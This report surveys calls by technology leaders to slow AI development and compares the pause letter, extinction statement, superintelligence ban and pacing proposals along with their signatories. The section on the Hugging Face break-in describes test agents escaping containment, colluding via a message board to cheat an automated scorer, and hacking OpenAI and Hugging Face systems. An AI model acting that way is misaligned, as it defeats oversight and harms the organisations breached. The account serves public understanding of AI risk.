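# Technology leaders who have called for slower AI development, and how their positions compare

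## What slowing AI can mean, and who has called for it

Since 2023, several well-known people in the technology industry have called for slower development of artificial intelligence (AI). Some, such as Steve Wozniak of Apple and Bill Gates of Microsoft, founded older companies and do not build AI themselves. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Others run the companies that make the most capable models: Elon Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Their requests differ a good deal, though news reports often group them together.

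Most of the argument is about *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of it is about *superintelligence*, a hypothetical AI that would greatly outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### Pause, prohibition and pacing

A *pause* is a temporary stop to training models above a stated level. The open letter of March 2023, which Wozniak and Musk signed, called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. People could have kept using existing models.

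A *prohibition* is a ban on building a kind of system until stated conditions are met. In October 2025, Hinton and Wozniak signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Such a ban could leave most of the industry alone, but someone would have to define in advance which systems it covers.

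*Pacing* means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping training, so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the best-known version of the idea. Companies would take enough time to align their models (make them pursue the aims their developers intend) and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. Amodei wants this confirmation to come from *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with employee-like access to an AI company who check whether it keeps its safety commitments. He points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

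The companies are still working out what a pacing rule would measure. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based on "pretraining loss" and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. No company would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss alone and still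 make its models more capable.

Under Pachocki's proposal, pacing can also turn into a pause, because a company that reached a limit before its monitoring was ready would have to stop until it was.

### Five questions for every position

A call to slow down can leave a lot unsaid. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which the company published in June 2026, argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The same demand is fair to make of a prohibition or a pacing plan. This report puts five questions to each person's position:

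1. What harm does the person fear?
2. What would cause it?
3. What action does the person ask for?
4. Who must act?
5. When would the restraint end?

The same harm from AI can have different causes, which call for different remedies. *Misuse* is people using AI to do harm, such as through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Misalignment* is an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It could lead to *loss of control*, where people can no longer correct or stop the system. A biological attack, for example, could result from either misuse or misalignment. Someone worried about misuse may be content with strict rules on who can access a finished model, while someone worried about misalignment has a reason to slow the training itself, since the danger may arise before the model is released.

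People who otherwise agree are divided over who must act. One company can stop immediately, but Anthropic argues that this would mostly change which company leads. Governments can bind every company within their borders, but critics warn of *regulatory capture*, meaning rules shaped to protect the established companies they are supposed to restrain. Amodei acknowledges that his own company, Anthropic, has been accused of this.

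The proposals differ on when restraint should end. The 2023 letter sets a date, the 2025 statement calls for restraint until scientific and public opinion changes, and Pachocki's limits would last until a technical milestone is reached. A date is easy to check, but it can pass before the underlying problem is solved. Conditions avoid that flaw, but people can disagree about whether they have been met.

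### The people

*אנתרופיק מציגה*, a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes, lists Altman, Musk and Hassabis among the supporters of the call Amodei made in his September 2026 essay. But *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, a Bloomberg report by Ghaffary from the same week, describes a split over who should act. Amodei wanted government regulation as well as industry support. Altman and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that AI companies would pace themselves safely. President Donald Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

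| Person | Role | Builds frontier models now? | Position in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder of Apple | No | Signed the 2023 call for a pause and the 2025 call for a prohibition |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft | No | Worries about misuse and jobs; doubted in 2023 that a pause by one group would help |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI scientist, formerly at Google | No | Wants binding limits; signed the 2025 call for a prohibition |
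| Jaan Tallinn | Co-founder of Skype, early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic | No | Wants binding limits; signed the 2023 call for a pause |
| Elon Musk | Head of SpaceX, whose AI unit makes the Grok models | Yes | Has warned about AI since 2014; backed Amodei's call in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | Yes | Wants pacing, with outside evaluators and government support (2026) |
| Sam Altman | Head of OpenAI | Yes | Backs a slower pace, which he expects companies to manage themselves (2026) |
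| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | Yes | Backed Amodei's call in 2026 |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Co-founder of DeepMind, at Microsoft since 2024 | Microsoft trains its own models | Said in 2025 that Microsoft would drop a system that might escape control |
| Jensen Huang | Head of Nvidia | Mainly supplies the chips | Expects AI companies to pace themselves safely (2026) |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Head of Meta | Yes | Would rely on independent evaluators and advisers (2026) |

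### Early warnings, 2000 to 2015

Technology executives were making this kind of argument long before chatbots. In April 2000, *Wired* published *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy was writing about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules). He thought all three were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect, because a bomb goes off only once but a robot or organism that copies itself can become many. The technologies would also need no rare materials or large facilities, so small groups or even individuals with the right knowledge could use them to cause mass destruction. Joy expected computers to be a million times as powerful by 2030 as the personal computers of 2000, which he thought would be enough for robots to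 rival and perhaps displace people.

He considered two other responses to the danger and rejected both. Escape into space would leave most people behind, and the danger might well follow those who left. Defensive shields would take too long to develop, and their side effects could be as dangerous as the threat. He instead proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main precedent was the unilateral decision of the United States to abandon biological weapons, which came before the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993).

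Joy's answers to the five questions are fuller than those in many later statements. He warned that self-replication and a commercial race that nobody was controlling could cause human extinction. Relinquishment would require governments to agree to it and verify compliance, and scientists to take an oath of conduct and report colleagues who broke it. But he gave no condition under which research might start again, so relinquishment is closest to an indefinite prohibition.

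Joy saw that verification would be the hard part. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that instruments can detect, but the technologies he feared had no clear line between commercial and military use, and inspectors would need to look inside companies that guard their secrets. His precedent, the Biological Weapons Convention, was also weaker than he made it sound. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published the following month, dismissed relinquishment as unrealistic. Anthropic raised the same verification problem 26 years later, noting in a June 2026 essay that a company can hide a training run far more easily than a country can hide a missile silo.

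The essay is dated on one point. Joy regarded runaway copying inside computer networks as a nuisance that would at worst take down a machine or a network, but the warnings of 2026 are largely about what software can do inside those networks.

The next prominent warnings were about AI specifically. By 2014 Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had both said that superhuman AI could bring enormous benefits but might also end the human race if people deployed it carelessly. In January 2015 they, the founders of DeepMind and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks to humanity's survival. The letter asked for research into making AI reliable and beneficial, but not for slower development. An accompanying twelve-page document set out research topics, including how people could correct a system after building it wrongly. In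 2015 the signatories could treat safety as something research would deliver alongside progress, and the demand for restraint came only with the joint statements from 2023 onwards.

### AI that helps to build AI

In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense. The models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, so he could not see what anyone would do with the extra time. Two developments in 2026 changed both his mind and the wider debate.

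One of them is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly overtake human intelligence. For decades this was a thought experiment. Anthropic now publishes figures on how far it has moved toward recursive self-improvement, although no company says it has fully automated the process.

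According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures lines of code and not their quality. The company also finds that Claude is much better at carrying out a research task than at choosing one. In a test on 129 moments where a researcher had gone off course, a recent model suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 moments where the researcher had already chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

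A later measure covers research as well as code. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work without people in any of the areas that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out many steps towards a goal on their own) were running at any one time on the company's main internal platform. Automated monitors checked every action, and about 50 high-priority cases a week reached a human reviewer. In one sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety work.

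It is harder to say how much all this speeds up the research. In a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates with low confidence that the effective speed-up of their labour was nearer 1.5 times. Redwood has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, and Anthropic itself expected the true figure to be lower than its staff reported.

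The most thorough outside check came in November from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports its main finding, that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's assessors had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so readers cannot retrace the reasoning. The acceleration is well supported, but estimates of its size depend on data that the companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the same criticism of the whole field.

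### The break-in at Hugging Face

The other development was a security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how agents running on these models, without being told to, escaped the isolated computers meant to contain them, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and then into Hugging Face.

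Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. They reported that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, used an improvised message board to help one another cheat on the test (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason these agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people. The effort was pointless because, according to OpenAI, its scorer did not make the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

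OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not realize the agents were doing this. By 11 July, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm three days later. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and on 21 July it said publicly that its models were involved. It reports no effect on customer data.

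This was misalignment in the plain sense, since the agents pursued aims their developers had not intended. It was less clearly a loss of control, because people could stop the agents once they noticed them, though that took more than a week. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot", and one of the outside investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, added that it might be the last one. Amodei went further, saying he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The investigators' findings do not test this forecast.

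The agreement with OpenAI narrowed their inquiry in other ways too. It covered the agents' behaviour almost entirely during the week of 7 to 13 July, although the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after that. It did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how effective its planned repairs would be. The public has only OpenAI's own account on those points. OpenAI delayed some of its training runs after the incident.

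## Four joint statements and what each one asks for

Technology leaders and AI researchers have signed four widely reported statements since 2023. The pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence asked outright for restraint. A one-sentence statement on extinction, published between them in May 2023, warned of a danger but did not ask for any particular action. Pacing the Frontier, which employees of AI companies published in July 2026, asked only for the means to slow development in future.

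### The pause letter, March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable six-month pause by every key developer on systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Other AI development could continue.

The companies were to use the time to write common safety protocols with independent experts, and outside auditors would check the results. Any system that followed the protocols would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on AI-generated material, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. The harms they listed included propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and the loss of control over civilisation. OpenAI had written that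 "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of computing power, and the signatories cited this and said that point had come.

The six months were a minimum, and the letter doesn't specify what should happen if the protocols were not ready by then. It would also allow powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, which could take much longer.

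The letter's threshold was also imprecise. The institute (FLI) argued in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) that the computation used in a training run is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above a certain amount, but it did not propose a figure. Outsiders could not have worked out the figure because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took. In April, Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

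Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute counted 27,565 on 5 May 2023 and 31,810 in August 2026, so nearly nine in ten signatures came in about the first six weeks.

Many AI ethics researchers objected that the letter drew attention away from existing harms, such as biased algorithms. One of these critics was Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the first paper in the letter's reference list. FLI replied that it was also worried about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that people could work on present and future harms together. It conceded that it might be wrong about the timing of human-level AI, which some readers considered hype, but pointed out that malicious people could already misuse existing systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk for decades, objected instead that six months was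 far too short and wanted an indefinite pause.

Some critics accused prominent signatories of wanting to shut out competitors, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a study of how to evaluate generative AI. FLI says its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts and the heads of several non-profits, and that the other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign. That account is a reason to doubt that Musk or another businessman shaped the text, but any of them could still have stood to gain from a pause.

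FLI's weakest reply was about foreign competitors. FLI argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up with the leading companies, but it also admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". A pause that short would therefore have ended before most of the letter's programme was in place. FLI hoped the pause would at least create the political will for the rest.

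### What happened after the letter

The pause never took place. No leading company announced one, and no government imposed one. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time", but he was correcting a claim in an early draft of the letter, not agreeing to pause. In May, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4. When the six months ran out in September, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling. FLI wrote on the letter's first anniversary that companies had instead invested vast sums in infrastructure to train ever larger systems.

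The letter may have had more effect on governments. FLI pointed out that in the same week a research group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO urged governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The group's president had signed the letter, so its complaint was hardly an independent response. In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House they would let outsiders test their models before release. The letter probably helped put AI on the agenda, but so did ChatGPT and GPT-4, and nobody can confidently separate their effects.

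### The extinction statement, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in California, published a one-sentence statement. It calls for reducing the risk of human extinction from AI to be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Time magazine reported that hundreds of AI scientists and other experts had signed it, including Altman, Hassabis and Amodei.

The sentence identifies extinction as the harm but leaves the report's other four questions open: what would cause it, what anyone should do, who should do it, and for how long. A person who signed it could support a complete ban, or carry on as before with a larger safety team. Fortune (2023) noted the contrast with Altman's earlier complaint, since the 22-word text has even less technical detail than the letter he had criticised. It also dropped the idea of a pause.

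The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. In a brief introduction, the organisers explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a succinct statement could open up the discussion. They also wanted to make it widely known how many experts shared the concern. They achieved at least that, since after May 2023 nobody could plausibly claim that only people outside the industry worried about extinction.

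*Measuring the Machine* covers the criticism of both 2023 texts together, but one charge it reports applies mainly to the extinction statement. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, observed that some of the leading signatories had the power to pause AI development themselves. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the statement but had not backed the pause letter. A company that stopped alone might only have handed its lead to a rival, as Anthropic argues. Its head could still have proposed a joint stop, but the statement contains no such proposal. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI policy, went further and called the statement "openly regulatory interference". The organisers' introduction deals with the first step, getting people to admit the danger, and does not say what the executives who signed should do next.

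The public seems to have been sympathetic. *Measuring the Machine* cites a survey by the research group Rethink in which 59% of 2,407 paid online respondents in the United States supported the 2023 statements. The figure does not separate support for a pause from general concern about extinction.

### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

Two and a half years later, FLI organised the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates to 22 October. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". The statement has no named addressee, but only governments could enforce such a prohibition.

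The signatories left the threshold for superintelligence open to argument. The statement's introduction describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), FLI's own account of the launch, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A company could build AI that meets the "most" definition years before it builds AI that meets the "essentially all" definition. Neither definition gives a regulator a test to apply before training begins, when the regulator could still prevent the system from being created.

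The conditions for lifting the ban are also hard to measure. In a national poll that FLI published with the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The poll is evidence that public consent was missing in 2025, but it does not establish how much support would count as "strong". Scientists may need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can reach a consensus that it would be safe, and a strict ban might rule those systems out.

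The people behind the statement would probably reply to such objections that it isn't draft legislation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a supportive blog post, Zvi Mowshowitz read it as a principle that nobody should, under present conditions, take a step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He did not think it had to include a specific policy. This is a fair defence of a short public statement, but Russell's description is hard to reconcile with the statement's use of the word "prohibition".

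FLI also presented the initiative as something other than a slowdown. Hardin writes that the signatories want controllable AI tools for specific problems in health, energy and education. On that view, a company could build such tools as fast as it liked, provided it stopped trying to build AI that surpasses people at everything.

Mowshowitz counted 32,214 signatures soon after the launch, and the Center for AI Safety later reported more than 50,000. FLI's website for the statement has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, while FLI's main website showed 134,015 in August 2026. The lower figure may be older.

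### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

Employees of the AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. They were worried about recursive self-improvement. They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for coordinating a slowdown do not exist.

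The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for development to slow down now. A month earlier, Anthropic had said that a credible pause needs a trigger, a condition for ending it and someone to adjudicate, and the request includes none of these. The signatories could answer that the tools would have to supply all three.

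News reports differed in how clearly they described the request. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported for CNN that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, more precisely noted that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause but wanted the option of one.

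Some signatories wanted more than that. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a public comment that survival required coordination to slow the race. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but considered it negligent not to have a plan. The text commits signatories only to preparation, so all three could sign it.

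Nolan called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague" and suggested this might reflect the unsettled state of American AI policy. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, defended the caution as the reason so many senior people could sign. He complained that opponents had ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and actually slowing down. Another common objection is that restraint would give China an advantage. The request for an international effort is meant to address this, but it depends on other governments joining, and the statement does not explain how to persuade them.

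John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, signed the statement. He wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

There were 1,134 signatures on the evening of 28 July. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 the next day, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, recorded 1,324 by 2 August. Mowshowitz also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. Senior researchers were much better represented than staff overall, and the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

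### Who signed which

The organisers of the first three statements list their best-known signatories first or name them in announcements. In the table, "not featured" means that a person is not among those prominent names, but they may have signed further down the list. For Pacing the Frontier, the table uses a copy of the full list that akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved on 28 July. It contains 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. "Not named" means that a person is not among the 867 names, and "n/a" means that they were not in the group of company employees who made the statement.

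| Person | Pause letter (March 2023) | Extinction statement (May 2023) | Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Pacing the Frontier (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Wozniak | Yes | Not featured | Yes | n/a |
| Bill Gates | No | Yes | Not featured | n/a |
| Elon Musk | Yes | Not featured | Not featured | Not named |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Yes | Yes | n/a |
| Jaan Tallinn | Yes | Not featured | Not featured | n/a |
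| Emad Mostaque | Yes | Yes | Not featured | n/a |
| Dario Amodei | Not featured | Yes | Not featured | Yes |
| Sam Altman | No | Yes | Not featured | Not named |
| Demis Hassabis | No | Yes | Not featured | Not named |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Not featured | Yes | Not featured | Not named |

The heads of the leading companies signed the texts that required the least of them. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the extinction statement, as did Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI. None of the four appears among the prominent signatories of the pause letter or the Statement on Superintelligence, both of which would have restricted their work. Amodei, who in 2023 saw little sense in a slowdown, is the only one of the four named on Pacing the Frontier.

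Two people in the table signed the pause letter while running technology companies with an interest in AI. Mostaque ran Stability AI, known mainly for image generation, and Musk launched a new AI company later that year. Neither had a model as capable as GPT-4 in March 2023, so the pause would have stopped their competitors first. This does not make them insincere, but they had less to lose by signing than Altman would have had.

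Employees were sometimes bolder than their chief executives. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, both researchers at DeepMind, signed the pause letter, though Hassabis did not. They were still at Google when they signed Pacing the Frontier three years later. Krakovna and Tallinn had both helped to found FLI, so their support for its letter was no surprise.

### What a signature proves

A name on a list does not always mean that the person signed. People shared the pause letter on social media before FLI was ready to publish it, and some of them maliciously added other people's names. FLI said on 31 March 2023 that it had improved its checks and that all the names at the top of the list were genuine, but it did not say the same about the thousands further down.

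Even a genuine signature can mean less than it appears to. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec, then students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories.

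Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several thought it unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

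They signed because they wanted to be heard. Some hoped to alert regulators or the public, and others to give cautious companies an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, believed that the companies probably had slowed a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. The signatories worried about fraud, political manipulation, lost jobs and people's emotional attachment to chatbots, among other things. Wozniak has also stressed the use of AI by scammers. A few signatories feared extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build anything stronger than GPT-4. The signatories all believed that development was going too fast and that AI could not be left to the free market alone.

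Struckman and Kupiec wrote the study for a university course, it has not been peer reviewed, and they admit that its sample is very small and biased. Only about a quarter of the people they approached contributed, and most of those were academics, so the study offers little evidence about why Musk or Tallinn signed. Its figure of more than 50,000 signatures for the letter is also far above FLI's count in the same month. But the interviewees approved how Struckman and Kupiec represented them, and a few people like Vardi are enough to support the central finding that someone could sign the letter while rejecting most of it.

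The extinction statement makes only one claim, so someone who signed it can hardly have disagreed with most of it. A signature on it is therefore better evidence of what the person believed than a signature on a longer statement, but readers can infer almost nothing from it about what policy that person would accept.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of a leader's position. Altman's name was not on Pacing the Frontier when it was published, but OpenAI endorsed the aim of developing tools to pace AI. That same day, Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

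## Steve Wozniak and Bill Gates: misuse, jobs and human judgment

Steve Wozniak and Bill Gates both worry mainly about what people will do with AI, but they have moved in opposite directions. In 2015 Wozniak expected machines to displace people, and by 2026 he mostly found chatbots disappointing. Gates was one of AI's best-known optimists until August 2026, when he warned of "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the present course, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

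### Wozniak's retreat from his 2015 forecast

In March 2015 Wozniak told the Australian Financial Review that computers would take over from humans. He agreed with Musk and Stephen Hawking that this would be very bad for people, and he imagined fast-thinking machines getting rid of slow humans to run companies more efficiently. By June he had softened the forecast, telling a conference in Texas that the machines would look after people as people look after pets. By 2018, CNBC reported, he was not scared of AI at all, because he had come to doubt that computers could think the way people do.

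Wozniak was still sceptical in early 2023. Paris Marx, a technology industry critic who writes the newsletter Disconnect, recalls that he went on CNBC the month before the pause letter. There, Wozniak cast doubt on the singularity, a supposed point at which machines escape human control, and questioned whether AI deserved to be called intelligent.

### Why he signed the pause letter

A month later Wozniak signed a letter that warned of losing control of civilisation. He explained why in several interviews that May. *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn’t scared of A.I* (Pringle, 2023) reports that he told Bloomberg he signed because people he trusted were signing and he wanted to be part of it, not because of anything he had read about the technology. He told CNN that he did not lead his life in fear and was not worried about AI itself. Marx writes that he also said in the CNN interview that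 people had overstated his support for the letter's specific arguments.

Wozniak distanced himself from the reasons for the request more than from the request itself. Pringle reports that he still wanted development to slow down. He told Bloomberg he wished people could think about AI a little before it arrived, and he compared this with the early internet. He thought spam would be almost impossible today if the internet's designers had made it possible to identify every user. He doubted that anyone would get such a chance with AI. Several signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed took a similar view.

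### Fraud and responsibility

In 2023, Wozniak feared fraud. He told CNN that the people who already send spam and steal passwords would use AI as a more powerful tool. In a BBC interview a few days later, he added that AI now sounds so intelligent that "bad actors" can more easily deceive others about who they are (Taylor, 2023, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*).

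His remedies applied after a company had built a model. He told the BBC that a human has to take responsibility for whatever AI generates, that AI content should carry a clear label, and that regulators should hold the large technology companies to account. He also suggested to CNN that developers could train AI to spot scammers' cleverly worded messages. The rules on labels and responsibility would mostly affect honest publishers, since a fraudster has no reason to label a fake message or put his name to it. The pause would not have helped much with fraud either, because scammers could have kept using GPT-4.

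He had little faith that governments would act well. He told the BBC that "we can't stop the technology" and that the forces driven by money usually win. According to Pringle, he also thought global regulation was impossible and gave the lack of worldwide agreement as one reason technology has so many bad sides.

### Wozniak in 2026

By 2026 Wozniak was complaining more about the quality of AI than about its dangers. In a CNN interview that March, he said he hardly used AI because its writing was "too dry and too perfect" and he wanted something from a human being (Rogelberg, 2026, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI*). In Fox Business' *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI*, he complained that the systems he had tried often answered direct questions with broad or unrelated information. He wanted reliable answers every time and to know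 that someone who understood feelings was doing the thinking. He also warned that people become dependent on such tools.

Wozniak says he seldom uses AI, so his impressions are weak evidence of what the best models can do. In the same year, Gates looked closely at one of them, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and concluded that it was in a meaningful sense a better programmer than he was.

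In spring 2026 Wozniak gave the commencement speech at Grand Valley State University in Michigan. In *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI*, the university's president, Mantella (2026), quotes one line: "You all have AI — actual intelligence." She writes that thousands of graduates cheered, while students elsewhere booed speakers who promoted AI. In her view, Wozniak was drawing a precise distinction between routine labour, which machines can take over, and judgment, which they cannot. That is a lot to read into a six-word joke, but it fits what he told CNN and Fox Business.

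### Can a sceptic want a ban on superintelligence?

In October 2025, Wozniak signed a call to prohibit superintelligence. This seems at odds with what he told the BBC in 2023, when he said he did not believe AI would replace people, because it lacks emotion. If he was right, superintelligence might not be possible, and a ban would be unnecessary.

The two positions are compatible, though, because Wozniak's complaints are about products he has tried and the prohibition is about a future system. His point about emotion does not rule out superintelligence, since a machine that felt nothing could still surpass people at science, strategy and programming. If superintelligence turns out to be impossible, banning it would do very little harm.

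But his stated worries do not explain why he signed. Fraud, unreliable answers and dependence all come from existing AI, which the prohibition would leave on the market. A fear he expressed in 2015 and later gave up would explain it, and he may have returned to that fear. He may instead have followed people he trusted, as he said he did in 2023, since the Future of Life Institute organised both texts. The second explanation fits his record better, but it is only a guess. Either way, his signature is good evidence that he wants caution, but it only weakly suggests that he expects superintelligence soon.

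### Gates's years of optimism

In 2022 OpenAI's leaders came to Gates's house to demonstrate what would soon become ChatGPT. He counts the demonstration as one of three times a technology has stunned him. The first was in 1980, when he saw a graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons that made personal computers easy to use. *The Age of AI has Begun*, his March 2023 essay, which SHRM, a professional body for human resources managers, republished, is enthusiastic about what AI could do for health and education in poor countries. But he warned that governments and philanthropists would have to make sure AI reduced inequality.

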